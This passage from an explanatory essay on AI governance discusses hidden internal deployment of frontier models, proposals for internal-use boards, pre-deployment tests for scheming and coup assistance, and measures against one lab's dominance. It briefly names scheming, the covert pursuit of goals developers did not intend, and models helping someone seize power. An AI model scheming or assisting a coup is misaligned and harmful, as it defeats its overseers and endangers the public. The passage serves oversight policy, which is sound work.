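The protection is much weaker where a lab needs nobody's permission, as when it trades shares through an ordinary broker or hacks a computer system. Political persuasion falls in between, since legislators have to vote but may not know who is influencing them. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents. If the gap extends to politics, a hidden model would be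 more dangerous for hacking than for political strategy, though a test of research papers is only indirect evidence of that.

They want society to become more resilient instead of relying on keeping models from people who would misuse them, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If labs withheld their best models, fewer criminals would have them, but hospitals and banks couldn't use them to find their own weaknesses. Resilience would then depend more on measures that work without access to the best models, such as backups and tested emergency plans.

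Rules inside the labs could limit uses of a model that neither rivals nor institutions limit. Stix and colleagues want labs to test models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend, before staff start using them. Written policies would set out who may use a model and for what. A technical team would run the tests and enforce the restrictions, and a separate board would decide whether to allow internal use. Selected officials would receive the results and a system card before internal deployment began. Stix and colleagues also propose new tests of whether a model would help someone carry out a coup.

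Other industries already accept limits before a product goes on sale. In the United States, a company that test-markets a new chemical must not exceed the quantity or number of exposed people it declared to the Environmental Protection Agency. A lab could similarly declare how many staff would use a model and how much of the lab's critical code the model could write. Stix and colleagues also think the EU's AI Act could already apply to internal deployment, because it covers systems a company puts into service for its own use.

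The choice of board members would matter a great deal. Stix and colleagues suggest independent experts or, once models affect national security, government officials, and say the Frontier Model Forum might serve provisionally. The Forum's members understand the technology, but they would learn exactly what their competitors were holding in reserve. Officials wouldn't have that conflict of interest, but Forethought warns against labs and the government getting too close, since each is supposed to check the other.

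Forethought also suggests ways to stop a leading project from becoming too dominant. One is to make it sell its competitors the weights of older models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective computing power. This measure counts better methods as if they were extra chips. At recent rates of growth in computing power and training efficiency, a tenfold difference is about eleven months of progress. The rule would help a lab that had fallen far behind, but not Birch, which already has an equally good model.

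Another proposal would require the leader to offer cheap API access to models close to its best. A hospital could then look for security flaws in its own systems with a model nearly as capable as Alder's, without waiting for Birch to help.
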